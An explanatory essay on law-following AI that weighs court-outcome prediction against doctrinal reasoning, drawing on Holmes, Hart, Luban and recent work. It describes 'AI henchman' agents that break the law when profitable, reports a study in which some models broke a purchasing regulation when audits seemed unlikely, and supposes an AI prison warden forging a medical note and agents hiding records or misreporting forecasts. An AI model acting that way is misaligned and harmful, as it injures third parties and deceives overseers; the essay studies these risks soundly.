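# Predicting court outcomes versus reasoning from doctrine as the basis of law-following AI

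## Two ways an AI agent could work out what the law requires

Law-following AI is a proposal for how to build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as sending messages, buying things, filing forms, and writing and running software. An agent works for a principal, which may be a person, a company or a government department. A law-following agent does what its principal wants unless that would mean breaking the law, in which case it refuses.

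To refuse unlawful acts, an AI agent needs a way to tell them from lawful ones, and legal theory offers two. The agent could forecast how a court would rule on the act, or it could reason from statutes and earlier decisions, roughly as a judge does. The debate between these two views of law is much older than AI. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a matter of predicting what courts will do, and the description has had critics ever since.

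### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the proposal, which is that agents should be loyal to their principals, but only within the bounds of the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) breaks this definition into refusing illegal orders and refusing illegal means. An order to extort money from a teenager is an example of the first. The second matters when an agent is given a legal order, such as to raise sales, and might find that fraud is the quickest way to carry it out. Illegal means are harder to catch because nobody has mentioned the law and the agent has to notice the problem by itself.

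O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they allow that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where agents exercise government power. Today's law places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, compare telling an AI to obey the law with telling a cow to. Their remedy is to make agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without necessarily having any rights. Until that happens, they count an agent's act as unlawful if a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law.

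O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with what they call an AI henchman. A henchman is also loyal to its principal, but it breaks the law whenever that serves its principal better than obeying it.

A good AI henchman would still avoid many offences, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because saving a few minutes is not worth a police search of the car. But it would have no other reluctance to break the law. It has no prison sentence to fear and no incentive to testify against its principal in return for a lighter one, and its principal may be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such agents to find buyers because each refusal makes an agent less useful to its principal.

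An AI agent needs its own method for working out what the law requires, because it would lose much of the speed that makes it worth using if it stopped to ask a lawyer every legal question. In hard cases, it should probably still ask one.

### Courts, precedent and doctrine

Both methods start from court decisions. Most legal systems arrange their courts in a hierarchy with a supreme court at the top. A trial court hears the evidence, settles the facts and applies the law to them. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, which mainly checks whether the trial court got the law right.

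A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must follow or give weight to. In common-law countries such as the United States, a higher court's precedents bind the courts below it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) draws on the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to explain why legal systems need precedents. The words of a rule have a settled core of meaning and a fringe where people disagree, and adding definitions never quite removes the fringe. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers lorries, but people could disagree about whether it covers electric scooters. Once a court has ruled on scooters, the next scooter case is easy to decide, and both sides in a case about a motorised skateboard can argue from that ruling.

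Doctrine is the body of rules, principles and precedents that lawyers use to argue for a legal conclusion. There is no single agreed method of interpreting it. A textualist judge gives most weight to the wording of a statute, while a purposivist gives more to its purpose, and the two can disagree about the scooter. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the interpretive method as a design decision, separate from the choice of which laws an AI system should obey. If the developers of an agent that reasons from doctrine don't choose a method, the agent's method will depend on its training data.

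Two courts matter particularly here, because researchers have tried to forecast both.

The US Supreme Court has nine justices, and its rulings on federal law, including the Constitution, are final. It chooses which cases to hear, mostly from the lower federal courts and otherwise from state courts that have decided a question of federal law. Between 2012 and 2019, it accepted about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 requests it received each year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Supreme Court Decides Which Cases to Hear* (2020). In most of the cases it hears, the Court decides whether to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

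The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 members of the Council of Europe. Most complaints come from individuals who have already tried their own country's courts. The court rules on each article of the Convention that the complaint properly raises. It can award compensation, but it cannot strike down a national judgment.

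### Forecast or doctrine

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who assigns market research to an AI agent. The agent begins collecting material from other companies' websites. Do those websites' terms of service allow this?

A predictive agent treats an act as lawful if it forecasts that a court would uphold the act. It would work out which court would hear a dispute over the data, set out the facts as that court would see them, look at how similar disputes have ended, and estimate the probability that the court would uphold the act. The method itself doesn't limit what information the agent may use, so if the judge's past votes predict the ruling better than the contract does, the agent includes them in its forecast.

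A doctrinal agent treats an act as lawful if its own reasoning from legal sources leads to that conclusion. For example, it would read a website's terms, ask whether they bind a visitor who never clicked "I agree", find the decisions on that point, compare their facts with those of its own situation, and reach a conclusion with reasons. Its confidence may vary, but it does not estimate what any particular judge will do.

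The two agents should often agree, since judges also argue from doctrine and a forecaster that ignored it would forecast badly. O'Keefe and colleagues list the choice between them as an open research question. They call forecasting the more intuitively appealing option but raise several problems with it. Participants in the workshop that Lawfare reported on similarly thought that predicting judgments may be useful, but that a legal system also depends on explanations, which a prediction alone doesn't provide.

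### Finding the law and having a reason to obey it

Neither predicting court outcomes nor reasoning from doctrine gives an agent a reason to obey the law. An agent can know that an act is unlawful and still do it. Much confusion about prediction comes from failing to separate knowing what the law requires from obeying it.

Kolt sorts theories of why people comply with the law into two groups. On the instrumental view, people respond to incentives and obey because the punishment outweighs the gain from the offence. Holmes's "bad man", who cares about law only for what courts will do to him, represents this view. On the normative view, compliance depends on people's attitude to the law, and someone who regards a rule as legitimate may follow it even when nobody is watching. This view is represented by Hart's "internal point of view", the acceptance of a rule as a standard for one's own conduct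 and other people's. Whether an AI system can accept a rule in Hart's sense is contested. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the question by requiring only behaviour, since designers can build an agent that acts like a person who takes the law as binding.

Someone can forecast what courts will do without sharing the bad man's motives. The two are easy to confuse because the bad man forecasts courts and also obeys the law only because he fears them. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) quotes Hart's counterexample, the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is, and a forecast might tell him.

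So there are four kinds of agent to consider.

| | Obeys to avoid sanctions | Obeys because it accepts the law as binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds the law by forecast** | Estimates the chance of a lawsuit, the likely ruling and the penalty, and breaks the law when the gain is larger | Estimates how a court would rule if the act came before it, and refrains if the court would probably find it unlawful |
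| **Finds the law by doctrine** | Reasons from statutes and precedents to see whether the act is unlawful, then breaks the law anyway when that pays | Reasons from statutes and precedents, and refrains if they make the act unlawful |

Some numbers show how far apart the columns are. Suppose an unlawful act would gain the principal 100. The penalty is 400, the chance that anyone sues is 10%, and the chance of losing if someone does sue is 90%. The expected penalty is

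0.10 × 0.90 × 400 = 36.

An agent driven by sanctions subtracts the expected sanction of 36 from the gain of 100 and acts, for an expected profit of 64. An agent that accepts the law as binding, and works out what it requires by predicting court rulings, refrains because there is a 90% chance that a court would rule against the act. It ignores the 10% chance that somebody sues, because that has no bearing on whether the act is lawful.

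If the chance of a lawsuit rises to 30%, the expected penalty becomes 108 and the sanction-driven agent refrains too, although the act is exactly as unlawful as before. At the original chance of a lawsuit, better legal reasoning would not change this agent's decision. If it studied the precedents, concluded that the act is clearly unlawful and expected certain defeat in court, its expected penalty would rise only from 36 to 40, and it would still act.

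(A 90% forecast makes the accepting agent's choice easy. At 55% its designers would need to have decided how much legal risk it may run, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.)

A lawsuit's chance of success can also be close to zero, as in a hypothetical case from O'Keefe and colleagues. An AI agent that runs a prison forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The state is immune from suit, the AI is not a "person" who can be sued under the federal civil rights statute, and the medical staff acted on a note they believed. The prisoner could have sued a human warden for damages. With an AI warden there may be no penalty to weigh, so an agent that obeys the law only to avoid penalties would have almost no reason to obey. Kolt also questions whether sanctions on the agents themselves, such as disabling them or confiscating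 their assets, would deter them, since their motivations may be too unlike those of people and companies.

Something like the difference between the columns already shows up in real models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt stated that a state regulation required vendors with an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400. When the prompt included only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which made breaking the rule cheaper on average, Gemini's compliance fell to 34% and Gemma's to 48%, while GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 stayed at 100%. When the prompt described a likely audit and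 a $7,200 fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%.

Each of these figures comes from at most 25 trials, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but drops of 66 and 52 points are far too large to be explained by the small samples. Because the prompt stated the rule, no model had to work out what the law required, so the differences come from what led the models to comply. Gemini is not a textbook henchman, though. An agent that only weighed costs would have had the least reason to comply when the prompt mentioned no penalty, yet Gemini complied every time in that condition. Mentioning a small penalty seems to have been enough to make Gemini weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule, instead of treating the rule as binding.

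A law-following agent belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and the henchman belongs in the left. An agent in the right-hand column obeys the law whether it works out what the law requires by predicting court rulings or by reasoning from doctrine. If it reasons from doctrine, it resembles a conscientious citizen with a law library. If it relies on prediction, it is harder to say whether it follows the law or only the courts. It gives up profitable acts because it expects a court would condemn them, even when no court will ever hear of them, but all it knows of the law is what it expects judges to do.

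## The case for prediction: law as a forecast of what courts will do

Holmes's *The Path of the Law* (1897) began as a speech to law students at Boston University, given while he was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. Holmes argued that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state. A person who loses in court may have to hand over money or go to prison, and people will pay to know in advance when that could happen. He therefore saw a lawyer's job as predicting what courts will do, and the study of law as learning to make those predictions.

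Holmes treated the rest of the law as an aid to forecasting. Reports of past cases supply the evidence, and statutes and textbooks put the forecasts into a general form that people can remember. He also used forecasting to explain which facts matter. A lawyer describing a client's contract doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat, because the lawyer expects that a court would rule the same way whatever the client wore.

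### Duty as a forecast

Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He defined a legal duty as a prediction that someone who does a certain thing, or fails to do it, will suffer for it by judgment of a court. He thought most people had the order backwards when they treated the duty as coming first and the penalty as an extra for those who breach it.

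Holmes argued for the prediction view by asking his audience to look at law as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for the ethical rules his neighbours live by, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of prison. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do to him, and doesn't care whether a rule follows from a principle of justice. Holmes thought this man's questions were only about the law, because he has as much reason as a good man to avoid trouble with the courts but no moral concerns to confuse with legal ones.

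The effect is clearest outside criminal law, which Holmes set aside. Statutes of his time let a mill owner flood a neighbour's land if he paid for it. Someone who wrongly took a neighbour's property and could not return it also had to pay its value. People call the first act lawful and the second wrong, but Holmes could find only two minor differences in their legal consequences.

Holmes treated contracts in the same way. The duty to keep a contract, he wrote, means a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't keep it, and nothing else. Suppose a builder agrees to put up a garage for $20,000 and then gets a better offer. If another builder would charge the customer $23,000, the damages for walking away are $3,000. If the better offer is worth an extra $5,000, Holmes's bad man breaks the contract, pays the $3,000 and is $2,000 better off. On Holmes's account, he has done all that the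 law required. But Holmes was willing to speak of a duty in the ordinary sense in the less common cases where a court orders someone to perform and can imprison them for refusing.

Holmes also worried about law's use of moral words such as "malice" and "negligence". He told the story of a parson who, three centuries earlier, had preached about a man who helped to torture a saint and then died in torment. The man was in fact alive, heard the sermon, and sued. The judge told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had told the story innocently, without malice. By 1897 a person could be liable for a false and plainly harmful statement made without ill will, yet lawyers still called such statements malicious in their court papers. Anyone who took the word in its moral sense would predict the result wrongly. Holmes wondered whether the law should drop its moral vocabulary altogether.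 He denied that this was cynicism, and called law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". He wanted students to put morals aside only while learning what the law was.

A doctrinal lawyer can also keep law and morals apart, so Holmes's case for forecasting over doctrine rests on a separate argument about logic. He held that legal principles don't settle hard cases by deduction, because a judge "can give any conclusion a logical form". A judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, for example. Holmes thought the reason for doing so was usually a view about policy, which the judge might not be aware of holding. He pointed to workplace injuries, where the rule was that employers paid only if they had been negligent, but juries generally found for the injured worker whenever a judge let them decide. Someone who knew only the rule would have forecast those cases badly.

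If Holmes was right about this, an AI agent that reasons from doctrine has to fill the gaps in the doctrine with its own preferences, while a predictive agent tries to find out how the court would fill them.

### What Holmes may have meant

Scholars disagree about what kind of claim Holmes was making, but many read it as a definition of law. In *The Descending Trail*, Alschuler (1997) puts the prediction theory first among four linked ideas that make up Holmes's concept of law, and *Holmes versus Hart* (2009) treats it as the first of six theoretical propositions in the speech.

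Hart and others objected to defining law as a prediction of court rulings because a judge can't find out what the law is by predicting their own ruling. *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (Luban 1997) retracts this objection, which Luban had made in four earlier publications. On Luban's rereading, Holmes thought that a judge's ruling is itself a forecast of where later judges will take the law, so the judge can get it wrong. Luban still rejects the theory, because Holmes's judge asks only which rule will win, and a judge ought to ask which rule is better. An AI agent is in an easier position than a judge here because it forecasts someone else's ruling.

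Luban is unconvinced by those who read the speech as advice to lawyers about how to serve their clients, because a client who cared only about consequences would want to know the chance of getting caught. When Luban was writing, the US tax authority audited about 2% of returns, and federal safety inspectors could reach fewer than 4% of workplaces each year. A lawyer advising a truly bad man would begin with those figures, though they concern how to break the law safely and not what the law is. Holmes's bad man never asks about them. Luban concludes that he is tamer than Holmes describes him, because he works out whether it is cheaper to obey or to pay, and then obeys or pays.

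On a third reading, the bad man is a device for setting moral language aside, and Luban thinks this reading covers the soundest parts of the speech. Much of private law has the form "do this or pay", and courts judge people's outward conduct more than their inner state. But Luban thinks Holmes exaggerated. Calling someone negligent is still a moral criticism, even in court. Courts also award punitive damages, and some of the largest awards took away the profit a company had expected to make by paying compensation instead of obeying. A good forecaster would have to account for such awards, so Holmes's own method counts against his claim that obeying and paying are legally equivalent.

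Luban, too, separates forecasting courts from the bad man's motives, and adds that a bad man has no special reason to forecast courts. A court order that no sheriff enforces doesn't matter to him, so he also has to forecast what sheriffs, police officers, business partners and neighbours will do. The reason for an agent to look to courts in particular therefore has to be their authority, since fear of consequences can't explain it.

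### From the realists to machine learning

The American legal realists, a loose group of lawyers and scholars most active in the 1920s and 1930s, took Holmes's idea in two directions. Karl Llewellyn extended it from courts to officials in general, writing in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that the law is what judges, sheriffs, clerks and jailers do about disputes, though he later regretted the wording. Jerome Frank narrowed it to individual decisions. He argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that the law for any particular person and set of facts is a court's decision on those facts, and that until the court decides there is only a guess. He also doubted that these guesses could be very good, because decisions depend so much on the judge's personality and on which witnesses the court believes.

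Neither version suits a law-following agent well. An agent that followed Llewellyn would have to count a prosecutor's habit of ignoring some offence as part of the law. If Frank was right about trials, the agent's forecasts would often be wrong.

Grant and Wischik (2020), in *On the path to AI*, compare Holmes's break with legal logic to computer science's later move from classical programming to machine learning. Classical programs follow step-by-step instructions, much as the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone expected lawyers to reason from rules to answers. Machine learning systems find patterns in large sets of examples and use those patterns to predict new cases, which is roughly what Holmes thought lawyers did with law reports.

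The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that an AI agent should find the law by forecasting. A language model learns by predicting text, yet it can still work through a statute clause by clause when asked. Holmes's best-known remark about data also fits the comparison less well than it seems to. When he said that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics", he was discussing whether old rules still did any good, not how to forecast rulings.

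### Why an AI agent might forecast courts

O'Keefe and colleagues note that Holmes's prediction theory could be wrong about the nature of law and still be a sensible guide for someone who has to act while the law is uncertain. When two people disagree about what a statute means, a court has the authority to settle the question, which neither of them has. Most American lawyers accept that courts have the last word on such questions, although some hold that the president and Congress may interpret the Constitution for themselves. An agent that defers to the likely ruling defers to an existing human institution rather than to its own opinion or its developer's.

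Predicting what courts will do also protects against strange readings of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent reasoning for itself might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. An agent with an odd theory of contract could do more damage than a human lawyer with the same theory, because a million copies of the agent could all act on it on the same day.

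Another advantage of forecasts is that people can score them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a violation counts as 1 and no violation as 0. A forecast of a 90% chance of a violation scores 0.01 if the court finds one and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

The score rewards forecasters for separating stronger cases from weaker ones as well as for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a court finds a violation in 70 of 100 cases. A forecaster who says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases, and has an average score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance of a violation in 60 of the cases and a 40% chance in the other 40, and the court finds violations in 54 of the first group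 and 16 of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better average score of 0.15.

Only other lawyers can assess a doctrinal argument, so it is harder to check than a forecast, which can be scored against the court's decision. This matters when an AI agent has a goal that favours a particular answer, because a clever agent can find a respectable legal argument for almost anything. O'Keefe and colleagues say that people will need some way to tell a good-faith reading from a rationalisation. A predictive agent could also cheat, for example by reporting a 30% forecast as 10%, but its scores would suffer if it did so often.

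Some forecasts can't be scored against court decisions, however. If an agent refrains whenever it forecasts a violation, nobody sues over the acts it gave up, so no court tests those forecasts. Developers can test the agent on past cases instead, but people mostly litigate to judgment when both sides think they might win, so these cases are a poor sample of the everyday acts an agent has to judge.

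Finally, probabilities can express how doubtful a legal question is. Take the start-up founder's agent that was collecting material from other companies' websites. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a court would hold the terms of service binding on a visitor who never clicked "I agree". Suppose also that, if the terms do bind, there is an 80% chance that the court would find that the copying broke them. The chance of a violation is

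0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48.

An agent that answered each question yes or no would conclude that the terms bind, that the copying breaks them, and that the act is therefore unlawful, although the act is slightly more likely to be lawful. A doctrinal agent could also reason with probabilities, but it would be less clear what they were probabilities of, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't.

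### The prediction rule and its free choices

The predictive agent's rule fits on one line:

Act only if P(V | F, A) < t.

Here V is the event that court C finds a violation, F stands for the facts, and A is the assumption that both sides argue the case fully. The vertical bar means "given". The threshold t is the highest risk of a violation that the designers will accept.

The rule assumes that the case reaches court, so it ignores the chance of a lawsuit, which an AI henchman would take into account. Holmes's bad man takes a similar approach when he asks his lawyer what a court would do, not whether he will end up in one.

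The designers have to choose the court, the date, the evidence and the threshold, and each choice can reverse the answer, so the rule is less exact than it looks.

The forecast depends on which court the agent predicts. Suppose an old precedent makes an act unlawful, but the supreme court seems ready to overrule it. A trial court has to follow the precedent, so the chance that it would hold the act unlawful might be 95%, while the chance for the supreme court might be 40%. If the threshold t for refraining is 50%, an agent that forecasts the trial court's ruling refrains, and one that forecasts the supreme court's ruling acts. The supreme court's final say seems to favour forecasting its ruling, but the US Supreme Court hears so few cases that the agent would be relying on a ruling that will probably never come.

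Trial courts bring a different difficulty because a great deal depends on one judge. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes the law for every law-following agent at once, and they expect people to put pressure on any judge with that much power. They suggest that a panel of trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Another difficulty is that some rules that bind the US executive branch rarely reach a court, so it is unclear what an agent would forecast.

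An agent that forecasts rulings has to choose a date for the forecast, because a court might hear the case years after the act. If the agent forecasts the ruling a court would give today, it uses today's judges and precedents. If it forecasts the ruling on the likely date of judgment, it has to guess at retirements, appointments and new decisions, and a rumour that a judge is about to retire could change what it treats as lawful now. Using the later date better predicts what will happen to the principal, but using today's date is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether something is legal.

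Courts decide cases on what the parties can prove. If the prediction is based only on provable facts, an agent can make its act more "lawful" by leaving no records. Designers can avoid this by requiring the agent to assume that the court knows everything the agent knows. The assumption also removes a difference between criminal and civil cases. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the chance of a conviction can be low even when the defendant almost certainly committed the crime. O'Keefe and colleagues would also forbid the agent from counting on bribes, perjury or a pardon.

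**The threshold.** Decision theory offers a way to set t. Let L be the cost of doing something unlawful and R the cost of refusing something lawful. If p is the chance of a violation, acting has the lower expected cost when p × L is less than (1 − p) × R, which gives

t = R / (L + R).

Suppose the AI refuses when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold, t. If a violation is as bad as a needless refusal, t is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, t is 10%, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. Designers could therefore set a very low threshold for murder and a higher one for jaywalking.

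A threshold near zero also has a drawback, because the agent would refuse any action whose legality a lawyer could seriously dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, and many legal rules exist only because somebody took a legal risk and ended up in court. But small risks add up, so an agent that takes a thousand actions, each with a 9% chance of being a violation, would commit about 90 violations on average.

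Designers also have to keep the principal's profit out of R, or a large enough profit will lead the agent to break the law. Suppose L is 900 and R is 100, so that t is 10%. If R rises with the profit from the act, an act worth 8,100 raises t to 90%, and the agent will do something it is 85% sure a court would condemn.

### Machines as bad men

Some legal scholars expect machines to work in much this way. Casey first applied Holmes's bad man to robots in *Amoral Machines* (2017), arguing that the debate about robots focused too much on morality and too little on the legal incentives of the profit-maximising firms that build them. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Lemley and Casey then argued that the robots themselves fit Holmes's description.

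Lemley and Casey's argument starts from two ways a programmer can forbid a robot to run red lights. The programmer can write an absolute rule, or can assign a penalty that the robot weighs against its other goals. An absolute rule makes the robot wait at the light even when an oncoming truck is about to hit it. People understand that the rule has exceptions, but a programmer would have to list them all in advance. Lemley and Casey therefore expected most robots to get penalties instead of absolute rules. A robot that weighs a fine against its other goals has no moral reluctance to break the law, so it will run the light whenever doing so is worth more than the fine.

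They didn't think this would work smoothly. The company that pays for an accident may not be the one that wrote the software, and somebody would have to put a price on every harm a robot might do, including vague ones such as a loss of privacy.

The argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. O'Keefe and colleagues count it among older work that assumed someone would have to translate the law into code. Language models can read a traffic law in plain English and recognise an emergency that nobody listed. They also don't all behave like the bad man. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, some models obeyed the rule even when breaking it was cheaper. The prediction rule doesn't fit either of Lemley and Casey's two options. It uses probabilities to determine what the law is, but once the risk reaches the threshold, no profit can justify the act.

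In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) accept that people could build machines whose overriding goal is to follow norms, but they still think it makes sense to treat some AI agents as bad men. Their main example is a trading agent whose only goal is profit. It learns that it can make money by spoofing, which means moving the price by placing orders it intends to cancel. Its designers did not intend this and could not reasonably have foreseen it, so none of them has committed an intentional crime. The agent lacks the moral capacities that would make it blameworthy. Nerantzi and Sartor call this a hard AI crime.

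Nerantzi and Sartor propose to deter AI agents instead of blaming them, under a system separate from criminal law. Economists have long modelled criminals as calculators who commit a crime when they expect to gain from it. Critics reply that real people are not so rational, and that it is wrong to punish people merely to deter crime. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither criticism applies to a machine that is designed to calculate and has no moral rights. The *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law is developing a similar idea. Agents would have a built-in compliance mechanism, possibly a deterrence formula, and only people who left it out or delegated carelessly would be punished.

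Deterrence depends on penalties large enough to make up for the cases that never reach court. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100, a 10% chance of a lawsuit and a 90% chance of losing it, the penalty that would deter an agent that only weighs costs would have to exceed

100 / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 1,111,

or about eleven times the gain. An agent that followed the prediction rule with a threshold of 10% would refuse the act whatever the penalty was.

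## The case for doctrine: law as reasons that bind judges and citizens

H.L.A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) contains the best-known attack on the prediction theory. Hart accepted that lawyers forecast rulings and that the forecasts are worth paying for, but he denied that a statement of what the law requires is itself a forecast. A legal rule gives judges and citizens a reason to act, and Hart thought the prediction theory left this out. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart about a great deal, but he also thought that a legal claim is more than a forecast. Several recent writers have applied similar arguments to machines.

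Hart and Dworkin were arguing about what law is, so their objections can refute Holmes's account of law and still do little to weaken the case for an AI that follows the law by predicting court rulings.

### What a judge does with a rule

The book's opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, discusses a judge who is punishing an offender. The judge treats the rule as a guide and its breach as the reason for the punishment, while a spectator might treat the rule as a sign that punishment is likely. The judge could truthfully tell the offender, "It was probable that I would punish you," but that would not justify the punishment.

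In a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argued that the prediction theory can at best cover statements of law by private people and their advisers. When a court states a rule, it is either disguising a free choice or stating a standard that it accepts as binding.

Luban reads Holmes as replying that a judge forecasts what later judges will do. This could work for one judge, but not for all of them. Suppose nine judges each vote the way they expect the other eight to vote. If they all expect "lawful", they all vote "lawful" and every forecast comes true. The same happens if they all expect "unlawful". Neither the statute nor the facts affect the result, so somebody has to decide on grounds other than a forecast before there is anything worth forecasting.

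A better reply is that Holmes was talking about advice to clients. Hart concedes that where a rule's wording leaves a case open, the most useful answer is often "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". An AI agent is usually in the client's place too. The start-up founder's agent only has to work out whether it may copy the websites, not decide a case.

Hart adds that these predictions usually depend on knowing that judges treat rules as standards. We can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally because we know that chess players accept the rule about bishops. A predictivist can agree, and build an agent that models judges as people who follow rules. But the predictivist must then admit that forecasting works only as long as judges themselves use a different method.

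The client analogy also fails for agents that exercise government power. An agent that decides benefit claims is more like the judge than the client. If it turns down a claim, the claimant is entitled to a reason for the refusal, and a prediction that a court would probably uphold the refusal doesn't provide one.

Hart raises a further objection, which predictivists can accept. He points out that a court exists only because rules give certain people the power to decide cases. Without those rules, nothing would distinguish a court's decision from anybody else's, so the law can't consist entirely of forecasts of court decisions. The prediction rule also depends on legal rules, because its designers have to name a court and need those rules to tell which bodies are courts.

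### Duties that nobody will enforce

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart compares law with a gunman's order to hand over money. The victim is obliged to pay because refusing would be dangerous, but nobody would say that the victim has an obligation to pay. Being obliged depends mostly on what a person believes and fears, while having an obligation does not. A man called up for military service has a duty to report even if he is sure he will never be caught.

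This creates a problem for anyone who defines a duty as a likely punishment. Suppose the conscript has fled the country or bribed the court, so he has no chance of being punished. On that definition, it would be a contradiction to say he still has a duty to report. But people often say such things, and everyone understands them.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the prediction rule from the previous section, because that rule assumes a full hearing and its designers can exclude bribes. An honest court that heard the conscript's case would find him in breach, so a predictive agent would recognise his duty.

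However, designers who make these assumptions are forecasting what a court would do if it were working properly, rather than what courts will do "in fact", as Holmes put it. To decide which influences to exclude, they need some view of what judges are supposed to do, and they can't get that from a forecast.

Hart also distinguishes fines from taxes in *The Variety of Laws*. The two can cost the same amount, but a fine implies that someone has broken a rule. He allows that the difference can fade, since people may cheerfully pay a fine that inflation has made trivial and come to see it as a tax. Holmes had treated this kind of difference as minor. The prediction rule can account for it because the agent forecasts whether a court would find a violation, rather than how much the principal would have to pay.

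In the same chapter, Hart argues that even criminal law works mainly by guiding people who read the rules and apply them to themselves, and that courts are secondary, stepping in when this fails. Explaining all law in terms of what courts do is like claiming that the rules of cricket are really instructions to the scorer. Most of an AI agent's acts will likewise never reach a court, so an agent that relies on predicting rulings must usually imagine a trial that will not happen. This is roundabout but needn't lead to wrong answers. An agent asking whether it may forge a signature, for example, can predict the ruling with near certainty, and will reach the same answer as it would from the rule.

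### A final ruling can still be wrong

People often say that the law is whatever the highest court says it is. Hart tests this with a game that begins without an official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, so a player's own count no longer affects the result.

Even so, the player is applying the scoring rule, as before. If the player counts 40 runs and a drunk scorer writes down 39, the error is the scorer's mistake and not a bad forecast by the player, even though the score of 39 stands.

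Hart contrasts an ordinary game, in which the scorer must apply a scoring rule, with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In the second game, players could only predict the score, and the scorer could never be wrong. Hart thinks real legal systems are like the ordinary game. New judges find rules already in place, such as the rule that Acts of Parliament are law, and they aren't free to ignore them. The system can survive some bad rulings, but if judges regularly ignored even the clearest statutes and everyone accepted this, it would become like scorer's discretion.

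Hart's own account of finality gives predictivists some support. Once a supreme court has ruled, he says, calling the ruling wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. A client who acted on the correct reading of a statute and then lost in the highest court still has to pay. Few people would want an AI agent that disobeyed final rulings whenever it thought the judges were wrong.

But this argument supports obeying rulings, and a forecast isn't a ruling. The scorer's mistake counts only once the scorer has made it. Suppose an agent manages flats for a landlord and finds that the local judge regularly misreads the eviction statute in landlords' favour. An agent that relies on predicted rulings would treat an eviction that the statute forbids as lawful, because it expects the judge to get the law wrong.

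### The internal point of view

Hart gives the example of an observer who has watched a traffic light for some time. The observer treats a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, much as dark clouds are a sign that it will probably rain. For the drivers, red is a reason to stop and a reason to criticise anyone who drives through. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. He thought that an observer who learned enough about a society's habits might live there without getting into trouble, but still miss what its rules meant to the people who accepted them.

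Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that the phrase means accepting the law's rules, not having an insider's view of the law, as many writers assume. Holmes's bad man is an insider, since he lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it, but he doesn't accept its rules. On Shapiro's reading, people accept a rule when they intend to follow it, criticise those who break it, don't object when others criticise rule-breakers, and express their criticism in words like "ought" and "wrong".

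Acceptance in this sense doesn't require moral approval. A judge might apply the law only to earn a salary, and other people might accept it out of habit or long-term self-interest. Hart also denied that acceptance requires a feeling of compulsion. This makes it easier to imagine a machine that accepts a rule, because it would need a lasting disposition to act and criticise in certain ways, but not necessarily a conscience.

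A predictive agent is like the observer at the traffic light when it forecasts a ruling, but it behaves like someone who accepts a rule when it gives up a profitable act because of that forecast, even though nobody would ever sue. The only rule it accepts is to do nothing that a court would condemn. It uses the rest of the law, from the speed limit to the statute on forgery, as evidence of how a court would rule.

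As Shapiro explains, Hart thought that a legal system needs its officials to accept a shared basic test for what counts as law, which he called the rule of recognition. Jaywalking can be illegal in a town where everyone jaywalks, because the ban passes the test that officials accept. On this theory, the law could survive even if millions of agents treated it as a prediction of what courts would do, as long as the officials themselves did not.

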